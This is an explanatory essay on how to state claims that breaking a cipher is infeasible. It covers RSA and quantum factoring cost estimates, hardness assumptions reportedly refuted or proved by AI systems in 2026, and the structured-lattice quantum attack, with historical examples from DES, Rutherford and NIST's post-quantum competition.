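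Volunteers had already broken DES over the internet, in efforts that used up to 22,000 people and more than 50,000 processors, according to O'Reilly, which published the EFF machine's design as a book. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999). But Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, pointed out that a huge public collaboration is no use for attacking real secrets because it can't be hidden. A machine in a basement can be. The RSA-129 effort is therefore weak evidence about a spy's budget, since a spy would have to find the same computing power secretly.

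### Estimates for quantum computers

For years, researchers have estimated how large a quantum computer would need to be to break RSA with Shor's algorithm. Qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, are error-prone, so designers spread each reliable *logical* qubit over hundreds or thousands of *physical* ones. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of qubits, each connected to its nearest neighbors, with one error per thousand operations.

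Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same hardware assumptions and reduced the requirement to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Much of the saving came from a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found in 2024. It works with remainders after division by many small primes and keeps only an approximate answer, so the machine never has to hold the whole number. Before then, researchers had generally assumed that arithmetic with an n-bit number needs at least n logical qubits to hold the number.

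However, this took 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive quantum logic operations, compared with about 3 billion in 2019. Gidney reduced the number to 6.5 billion. Gidney also found a way to prepare the special quantum states that those operations use up with fewer resources, and stored idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352.

The latest estimate for the same type of hardware is from Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. They noticed that the calculation looks up an entry in a separate table for each small prime, always at the same position, so one lookup can serve many primes.

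| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | About 5 days | About 120 million |
| Sharma and Lau, smaller machine | 1 million | 2.66 days | 64 million |
| Sharma and Lau, faster machine | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours | 52 million |

The improvement is smaller in qubit-hours (qubits multiplied by hours) than in the headline numbers. The 2025 design needs a twentieth of the qubits but about three-quarters of the qubit-hours, so most of the improvement came from using a smaller machine for longer. That is still very useful to an attacker, because qubits are scarce and an attacker can wait for days. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is also smaller than it looks. Using their own timing model, Sharma and Lau estimate that Gidney's design would take 3.10 days, so their improvement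 at that size is about 14%.

Other estimates are far lower because they assume better hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates fewer than 100,000 qubits for a run of about a month. But *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that each qubit would have to connect to ten others in a layout that doesn't fit on a flat grid, and that such a machine might be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that resists one of the two main kinds of error. If that resistance lasts only about an hour, the number of qubits roughly doubles to 45,000. Plotting these estimates alongside Gidney's would confuse progress in algorithms with more optimistic assumptions about hardware.

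Current quantum computers have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. For a machine with 2,000, the gap was about 13 bits under the 2019 estimate and 9 under the 2025 estimate, a drop of four bits with no change in hardware. Qubit count is only a crude measure of B, since the machine also has to correct errors fast enough and keep running for days. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten on the same hardware, but still wanted vulnerable systems phased out after 2030, writing, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

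### Whose budget

A cost can be out of reach for one attacker and within reach of another. Atkins and colleagues thought that breaking a 512-bit key would take about 5,000 processors, several million dollars and a few months. If the cost was $5 million, it was 100 times the budget of a thief with $50,000, a margin of almost 7 bits, but only half the budget of an agency with $10 million, a margin of −1 bit. The claim "Nobody can afford to break this key" therefore held for the thief but not for the agency. The value of the message also matters, because an agency that could spend $5 million would not have spent it to read one credit card number.

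The same split appeared in September 2026, when researchers found a way to forge some RSA signatures without factoring the modulus. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes the attack as practical against 1,024-bit keys, which are already obsolete, and reports that it lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, writes that such attacks are within the reach of states but not yet very practical.

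Money is also a poor measure of the computing power an attacker can get. The RSA-129 team paid almost nothing for its computing, because people lent it. In 1994 the internet had at least 3 million machines, and Atkins and colleagues calculated that all of these machines together could have factored the number in three hours. The team thought it could recruit 100,000 machines by honest means, and ruled out releasing a virus to take over more. A criminal might release one, and a budget in dollars would then leave out most of the attacker's resources.

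Renting has a similar effect. EFF's machine took a team of specialists most of a year to build. By July 2012, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, two security researchers had put a service online that let the public recover a DES key in about a day. Customers needed neither chips nor engineers, so the cost of building a machine no longer protected data encrypted with DES.

AI labor is harder to fit into the two premises because it can change both. An attacker can use it like any other cheap labor, to write code and run a known attack, but can also spend some of B on having it look for a better attack, to reduce C. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers made it cheaper to forge signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys and also found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and above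 remained secure. Sharma and Lau also developed their quantum circuits with a team of AI agents. A margin calculated with C held fixed is too large if the attacker can afford a few thousand such agents.

The best attack found so far may be known to only a few people. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were not publishing their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

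Outsiders had to guess which systems the weaknesses affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using either system was affected. The 2^112 in the worked example is therefore the publicly known value of C, and a few people may know a lower one.

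### Stating the claim properly

A well-stated cost claim about RSA would read something like this:

Factoring one 2,048-bit RSA number on ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations with the methods published up to November 2026. If a machine costs $1,000 a year and performs a trillion operations per second, an attacker who spends $10 billion in one year can perform about 2^88 operations. Factoring the number would take roughly 16 million times as many.

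This wording of the claim is clumsy, but a reader can check each number and replace any that look wrong. It specifies factoring as the attacker's goal. Forging a signature is a separate goal and needs its own C. The wording also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover quantum computers or unpublished methods.

The claim should also give a probability of success, because doing part of the work gives the attacker a chance of success in some attacks but not in others. Someone who tries a thousandth of a cipher's keys has a one in a thousand chance of reading the message, but someone who does a thousandth of the sieving for RSA-129 can't use the results to factor the number. A margin of 10 bits against key search therefore leaves a small chance of success, and an attacker with a million targets will probably get into some of them.

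The resources needed for a known attack can be stated very precisely. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA as a formal theorem, with an explicit probability of success and a list of the resources required. AI agents wrote the theorem for the proof checker Lean. But such a theorem shows only that this attack needs no more than those resources. The defender wants to know that every attack needs at least that much, which is much harder to establish.

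Finally, the claim needs to include the date after which the secret no longer matters. Tsai quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. For a password that changes every month, this year's B and C are enough. Medical records that must stay private until 2060 need a margin that holds against the methods and budgets of 2060, which requires projecting B and C to that year.

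## Hardness assumptions: what is proved and what has only resisted attempts

A *lower bound* is a theorem that every attack on a cipher needs at least a stated amount of computation. Nobody has proved a useful one for any public-key system in practical use, so cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that no efficient method exists for a given mathematical problem. In October 2026, AI systems refuted some of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science and proved another. No cipher in daily use depended directly on any of these, but people had believed them for much the same reasons they believe RSA is hard to break. A result in November affected ciphers that millions of people use.

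### Why there is no theorem

Lower bounds are hard to prove because they have to cover every possible program. For a public-key system, proving that no efficient attack exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those for which it can efficiently check a proposed answer. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Finding a private key is a problem in NP because anyone can test a candidate against the public key. If P and NP were the same class, there would therefore be an efficient way to find every private key.

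Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that a cipher is safe. It would only rule out methods that are efficient on every input, so an efficient method could still break almost every key. Nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP. The theorem would also only describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it would not establish how hard it is to break a 2,048-bit key.

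In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright and had to work from assumptions, such as the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. Fortnow thought that nobody could be completely confident in these assumptions but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, a forecast that held for ten years.

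The nearest thing to a breakthrough on lower bounds came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that researchers had worked on since the 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, and circuits that can only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved such a circuit for an n × n table needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates, where Ω hides a constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but it starts very low. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 table is about 520,000 gates, fewer than the table's million entries. So a proved lower bound could still be useless at a practical size. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary programs, which can do more than add and multiply.

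### A security proof is a reduction

A security proof for a public-key system is nearly always a *reduction*, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution to some other problem, X. The system is therefore secure against efficient attacks if X has no efficient solution.

Michael Rabin published an unusually clean example in 1979. Rabin's cipher uses a public number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender writes the message as a number, squares it, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Anyone who has the primes can work back to the message. Suppose a codebreaker who doesn't have them has somehow found another way to do it. Someone who wants to factor N can then use the codebreaker's skill:

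1. Pick a random number x, square it, and give the codebreaker the remainder after division by N.
2. Get back a number y whose square leaves the same remainder.
3. Find the largest number that divides both x − y and N.

Take N = 1817 again, the number from the quadratic sieve example, and x = 204. Dividing x² by N leaves a remainder of 1642. Four numbers below 1817 have squares that leave this remainder: 112, 204, 1613 and 1705. The codebreaker can't tell which of them was x. An answer of 112 gives the factor 23, as before, and an answer of 1705 gives the other factor, 79. The other two answers don't help. Each attempt therefore has an even chance of working, and ten attempts in a row fail about once in a thousand times.

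Anyone who can read messages in Rabin's cipher can factor N with about twice the effort. If factoring N takes at least 2^112 operations, reading a message therefore takes at least about 2^111. Many reductions lose more than a factor of two. If factoring N required reading a million messages, the guarantee would be only about 2^92 operations.

Rabin's guarantee is conditional, because he proved nothing about how hard factoring is. It also depends on what counts as an attack. If the owner of the key is willing to decrypt numbers that strangers send in, the owner does the codebreaker's job, and a stranger can break the cipher by factoring N with the same three steps used to argue that it is safe from eavesdroppers.

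RSA's inventors had no proof that breaking RSA is at least as hard as factoring, and in September 2026 researchers forged RSA signatures without factoring anything.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theorists use reductions to connect problems, and most of these connections can be traced to 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets all of them. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

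The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. The strong version, SETH, holds roughly that this factor approaches 2 as the clauses get longer. In August 2026, the open-problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gave about 1.307 as the best factor achieved for 3-SAT and listed ETH as the reason not to expect an algorithm that eliminates the fixed factor.

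Two AI systems found such an algorithm in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core idea to 16 October, when an internal Claude model produced it with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, or very roughly a hundred novels' worth of text. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, and two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs. Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out minor factors, it is

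2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the factor per variable falls towards 1 as n increases, but extremely slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula doesn't beat the old 1.307^n until there are about 2^560 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through its parameters and found that it tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of it will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

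ETH mattered because many other results depended on it. It implied that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people (the Clique problem) takes exponential time. SETH implied that no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two strings of n letters, the fewest changes that turn one into the other, in much fewer than n² steps. These conclusions have lost their support, but as Fortnow points out, that doesn't make them false, because "if A then B" gives no information about B when A is false. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up everything in NP. For example, translating the Traveling Salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

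Two more modest assumptions were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and theorists believed that this needed essentially n² steps. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic has an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2%, ignoring constant factors. Anthropic also reduced the time for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from n³ to n^2.9995, for integer distances. These improvements did carry over to other problems. Some 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, with reductions in both directions, so each of them now has a slightly faster algorithm too.

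Gasarch's post includes a draft from two years earlier giving reasons to believe these assumptions. Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which Gasarch called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. There was a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, because an efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would efficiently solve everything in NP. Gasarch wished for a comparable theorem about 3SUM but didn't have one, which left only personal opinion. After the refutations, Gasarch suggested falling back to weaker conjectures, such as that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm slightly faster than that.

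### The Unique Games Conjecture

A hardness assumption can also become a theorem. In a *unique game*, a player gives each point one of k colors. Each rule links two points, and the color of either determines which color the other must have. If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a color for one point settles the colors of all the points linked to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the rules can be obeyed at once from one in which at most 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

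On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate, among solutions to 372 open problems. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. One of them is Max Cut, which asks for a division of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method always reaches at least 87.8% of the maximum. The claim that no efficient method can guarantee more used to depend on both Khot's conjecture and P ≠ NP, but since the October proof it depends only on P ≠ NP.

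| Assumption | Outcome | Effect on results that used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETH and SETH | False | Hardness of Clique and edit distance loses its support |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | False | Equivalent problems get slightly faster algorithms |
| Shortest routes need about n³ steps | False for integer distances | Equivalent problems get slightly faster algorithms |
| Unique Games Conjecture | True | Limits on approximation now need only P ≠ NP |

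Experts predicted these outcomes poorly. Theorists widely believed ETH, and many doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, never did. Most hard problems remained unsolved, however. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, and none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to resolution.

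### Lattices and the false alarm of 2024

NIST's main post-quantum standards rest on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The usual assumption is that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. Someone chooses secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. For example, if the secrets are 3 and 5, and arithmetic starts again from 0 after 16, then 4 × 3 + 9 × 5 equals 6, but the published answer is 7. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secrets. With small random errors and hundreds of unknowns, the best known attacks turn the problem into a search for an unusually short step between lattice points, which takes an enormous amount of work.

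The equations can be *unstructured*, with every coefficient chosen independently, or *structured*. In NIST's structured schemes, one row of 256 coefficients determines a whole 256 × 256 block, because each later row is the previous one shifted by one place with one sign changed. This keeps keys small and calculations fast, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a 63-page paper describing a quantum attack on lattice problems, and for eight days the attack appeared to work. Schneier's essay *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts how it failed. The first eight of the algorithm's nine steps prepared a quantum state, and the ninth relied on that state being periodic, which it wasn't. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick each found the mistake independently. No experiment could have exposed it, because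 no existing quantum computer could run the algorithm.

Cryptographers disagreed about what to conclude. Craig Gentry, who invented a well-known type of lattice encryption, thought that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. Adi Shamir thought the episode showed how much people had yet to discover about quantum attacks on lattices. Schneier agreed with Shamir, noting that researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but far less time on quantum methods. The lack of a known attack was therefore much weaker evidence of security against quantum computers than against ordinary ones. The events of November 2026 suggest that Shamir was right.

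### A "galactic" attack

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers results about lattices. Two weeks later, they published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Its running time depends on n, the size of each structured block, and on the rank k, the number of blocks along each side of the table of coefficients. For a fixed k, it takes n^(O(log n)) steps.

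Mathematicians call this running time *quasi-polynomial*. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n. Ignoring the hidden constant, as n rises from 256 to 65,536, n^(log n) rises from 2^64 to 2^256, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^65536. Cryptographers had expected the running time of any attack on these lattices to grow more like 2^n, even with a quantum computer.

At n = 256, however, the attack needs far more than 2^64 operations, because the hidden constant multiplies the exponent, and a factor of 16 would turn 2^64 into 2^1024. CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short for ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's standard for exchanging keys. NIST designed that version to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key. The reviewers called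 the new attack's scale "galactic". Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes running times longer than the life of the galaxy, on quantum computers that don't exist. The attack left ML-KEM's security margin unchanged, because cryptographers already knew attacks that need far fewer operations.

The discovery is about *asymptotic* security, meaning how the computation needed for an attack grows as the problem gets bigger. ML-KEM and its companion for signatures, ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k. The computation the new algorithm needs grows very quickly with k, which favors the defender for now. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update from Aaronson that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve how the algorithm scales with k. A third NIST scheme, FN-DSA,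 is more exposed in principle because it gets stronger by raising n, from 512 to 1,024. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, judges all these sizes much too small for the attack to matter.

CIRG nonetheless expects improvements in the near future, and considers it an open question whether they will make real keys easier to break. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that people very often improve the constants in a new algorithm. Gidney's twentyfold cut in the qubits needed to factor an RSA number is a good precedent, although breaking ML-KEM would require a far larger reduction. By contrast, Anthropic said that nobody could extend the method into a practical threat, according to a BBC report that Tsai relays. Unless Anthropic has a lower bound to support this, it is another "cannot" claim based on the absence of a known technique.

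The same set of papers made unstructured lattices look safer. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the set strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence of their security. Aaronson asked in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for a problem with less structure, and never got an answer that fully made sense.

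CIRG's recommendations follow from its view that the standards are unbroken but less certain than before:

- Organizations should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.
- They should use the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM this means a larger k, which also makes the new attack costlier.
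- They should combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems in which engineers can quickly replace a scheme.
- NIST and other standards bodies should give priority to more varied public-key systems, even less efficient ones.
- AI labs should work with cryptographers and publish their findings, including what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort went into each.

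Ryan advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace keys is a bigger risk than the attack.

### Infeasible, or just no known algorithm?

Logically, "breaking this public-key system is infeasible" amounts to "nobody knows a feasible way to break it", because nobody has proved that breaking it requires an infeasible amount of computation. A security proof shows only that breaking the system is at least as hard as solving another problem, such as factoring, which has not been proved infeasible either.

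Factoring deserves more trust as a hard problem than a puzzle invented this morning, even though nobody knows an efficient method for either. The best argument for giving hardness assumptions more credit is that they have survived attempts that should have succeeded if an easy method existed. Reductions add to those attempts, because anyone who spent years looking for a much faster way to compute edit distance was also trying, perhaps without knowing it, to refute SETH. A problem's structure helps too, because cryptographers can see from it where an attack is likely to come from. People had worried about the extra structure in NIST's lattices before anyone could exploit it, as Anthropic's algorithm now does.

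ETH was false, even though it had most of these advantages: it was 27 years old and a large body of theory depended on it. Part of the explanation may be that a paper which assumes ETH does not try to refute it, so the number of results built on an assumption overstates how hard people have tested it. Reductions also make failures spread. CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the refutation of ETH to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

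Aaronson's stated confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Such small changes are reasonable, because the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from running in polynomial time.

The asymptotic and practical claims can fail separately, which matters to anyone with a file to protect. ETH could be disproved without making any real instance of 3-SAT easier to solve. RSA-129 was factored using a better algorithm than earlier ones, though still not an efficient one for ordinary computers. An assumption about growth therefore can't replace an estimate of how much computation it would take to attack a particular key, and that estimate always comes from the best known attack.

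Confidence in such an estimate should depend on who has looked for a better method, with what tools and for how long. Cryptographers know this roughly for human researchers but mostly not for AI systems, because labs tend to announce the problems their models solved and say much less about the others. A list of the ciphers that a strong model failed to break, with the computing time spent on each, would be better evidence than the age of the problem.

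## Claims that no technique is known

When cryptographers say that nobody can find a collision in SHA-256, they mean that nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Such inputs must exist, because the function has more possible inputs than outputs. A program that just prints one such pair, X and Y, would be a few lines long and finish in well under a second, so the claim would be false if it were about what programs can do. That program exists in the sense that every possible string of characters exists, but nobody knows which X and Y to type into it.

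The usual style of definition for collision resistance requires that no efficient program outputs a collision, and no fixed hash function can meet that requirement. People mean that no such program is "known to man", which seems hard to express mathematically. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, named this the foundations-of-hashing dilemma. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a blog post on the same problem, jokes that an honest definition would have to mention working conditions at a leading codebreaking lab.

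For any single target, there is a short program that prints the answer, because the answer can be written into the program. One such program prints the two prime factors of the RSA number on a particular bank's website, and another prints the key to an encrypted file on a stolen laptop. The claim "no program can open this file quickly" is therefore always false. The file's owner can only claim that nobody who might want the file has such a program or a practical way to get it.

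Theorists usually avoid the problem by pretending that the hash function has a key. They imagine a huge family of functions, with one picked at random after the attacker has finished writing the program. A program that stored a collision for every function in the family would be far too long. This assumption is reasonable for RSA, where people do generate keys at random. But Rogaway points out that NIST never indicated that it had picked SHA-1, an older hash function, at random from a family. SHA-1's starting constants, which begin 67452301 EFCDAB89, don't look random either. An attacker also wants a collision in the one function that NIST published.

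### Explicit reductions

Rogaway's remedy leaves hash functions alone and changes the wording of theorems about them. A traditional security theorem for a system built on a hash function has this form:

If there is an effective attack on the system, then there is an effective program that finds collisions.

For a fixed hash function the second half is true whatever happens, so the theorem tells the reader nothing. Rogaway replaces it with:

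If you know an effective attack on the system, then you know an effective program that finds collisions.

To prove this version, a mathematician has to write out the procedure that turns the attack into the collision finder. Rabin's argument about factoring already has this form, since anyone who can read the messages can follow its three steps to factor N.

Digital signatures are a simple example. To sign a long contract, people normally hash it and sign the short result. Suppose a forger can ask for signatures on some contracts of their choice and then produce a valid signature on a new one. Either the new contract has the same hash as one of the earlier contracts, or it doesn't. If it does, the forger has found a collision. If it doesn't, the forger has signed a hash that the owner of the key never signed, and has therefore broken the underlying signature method. Rogaway writes out two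 programs, one for each case, and proves that

(chance of finding a collision) + (chance of breaking the signature method) ≥ (chance of forging a contract).

If the forger succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of the two programs succeeds at least 5% of the time and takes only slightly longer than the forger. A stronger form doesn't require anyone to understand the attack. If somebody has a sealed box that forges contracts, the procedure can use the box without modification.

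Rogaway prefers such theorems because they describe the present. If forging a signature gives a way to factor huge numbers, and nobody can factor them for another hundred years, then nobody can forge the signatures in that time either. This holds even if an easy factoring method exists in principle.

An explicit reduction shows that people who don't know how to solve one problem don't know how to solve another either. If an intelligence agency can't find collisions, for example, it can't forge contracts. The theorem doesn't show what the agency can do, so somebody still has to find out who has looked for collisions and how hard they tried.

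When Rogaway wrote the paper, in January 2007, nobody had published a SHA-1 collision, although cryptographers already had theoretical attacks. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI released two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. After that, anybody could write the program that prints a collision. Only people's knowledge of SHA-1 had changed between those dates. A claim that no technique is known must therefore specify a group K and a date t, just as a claim of computational infeasibility must specify a compute budget.

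### Rutherford's moonshine

People often drop both K and t and treat the claim as a statement about nature. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced. Protons and nuclei also repel each other, because both have a positive charge.

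Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report in *The Times* and was annoyed. He soon thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, also in Rutherford's laboratory. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the two could produce four, and the four could produce eight, without anyone having to aim particles at nuclei. After eighty doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

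Szilard didn't know of an element that behaved like this, and spent years investigating the wrong ones. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium splits when neutrons hit it, and experiments in 1939 showed that it gives off more than enough neutrons. A team in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

"Nobody knows how to get useful power from atoms" was therefore true when Rutherford spoke and for more than five years afterward. Rutherford's calculation about protons was also right. The mistake was to generalize from one poor method to all methods. Physicists made the same mistake about the energy needed for computing. Szilard applied for a patent on his idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, so a physicist who searched the published literature in 1937 would not have found the idea.

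### Known in private

A claim that no technique is known can be false when someone makes it if the people who know the technique keep it secret. The best-documented case concerns DES, the cipher that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine later broke by trying keys.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and then looks up the result in eight small tables called S-boxes. In *differential cryptanalysis*, an attacker gets somebody to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and follows the difference through the rounds. Mixing in the key leaves the difference unchanged, for much the same reason that the duplicate pads canceled out in the Venona telegrams. The S-boxes change it, but some differences come out more often than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use this bias to work out parts of the key.

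Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, and their later work gave the first attack on the full DES that needed fewer steps than trying every key. The attack was impractical because it required about 2^47 chosen messages. The S-boxes resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than random tables would have. Biham and Shamir explain why in a remark they added to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* shortly before the book went to press. Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, had just revealed that the team knew about the technique in 1974. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* later described the safeguards the team had built in, which meant that an attacker needed more than 10^15 bytes of chosen text.

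The NSA had asked IBM to keep the method secret. Coppersmith explained that it was powerful against many ciphers and that publishing it might have harmed national security. For about sixteen years, any academic who said that nobody knew a general attack of this kind was wrong and had no way to find out. DES users lost nothing and even gained a stronger cipher, but people were at risk if they used ciphers whose designers had not heard of the attack. One such cipher was FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the late 1980s, which Biham and Shamir credit with prompting the first version of their method.

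### Survivors that fell

Joseph Bramah, a London locksmith, patented a lock in 1784 that used a ring of sliders instead of ordinary levers. From about 1790, his firm displayed one in its Piccadilly shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. The American locksmith Alfred Hobbs did so in 1851, during the Great Exhibition, after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Hobbs kept steady turning pressure on the lock, which made sliders bind against the mechanism so that he could work them into position one at a time.

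The lock had been on display in a shop window for about sixty years, but most people who passed it were not trying to pick it. Hobbs may well have put more skilled effort into it in those two weeks than all the other challengers had in the previous decade. The time on display is also not a measure of how hard his method was to think of.

SIKE was a public-key scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, and its underlying idea dated from 2011. Its designers entered it in NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017, and in early July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round for further study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Its main tool was a theorem from 1997. Specialists had studied SIKE for years, but few of them were very familiar with the area of geometry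 behind the theorem.

Stories like these show that such claims can fail, but not how often. People remember Rutherford's and Bramah's claims because they later failed, and rarely tell stories about locks that were never picked. Estimating the failure rate requires a complete list of claims, drawn up before anyone knows the results. NIST's competition supplied one when it accepted 69 submissions in late 2017, all from people who thought their designs were secure.

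Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, report that 8 of the 69 schemes had been attacked by the end of 2017, some of them within days. A year later the number was 22, about a third. Of the 61 schemes not attacked in the first few weeks, 14 (23%) were attacked during the following year. Some attacks showed only that a scheme was somewhat weaker than its designers had promised, while others broke the scheme completely, in some cases with a script that anyone could run. SIKE had not been attacked by the end of 2018.

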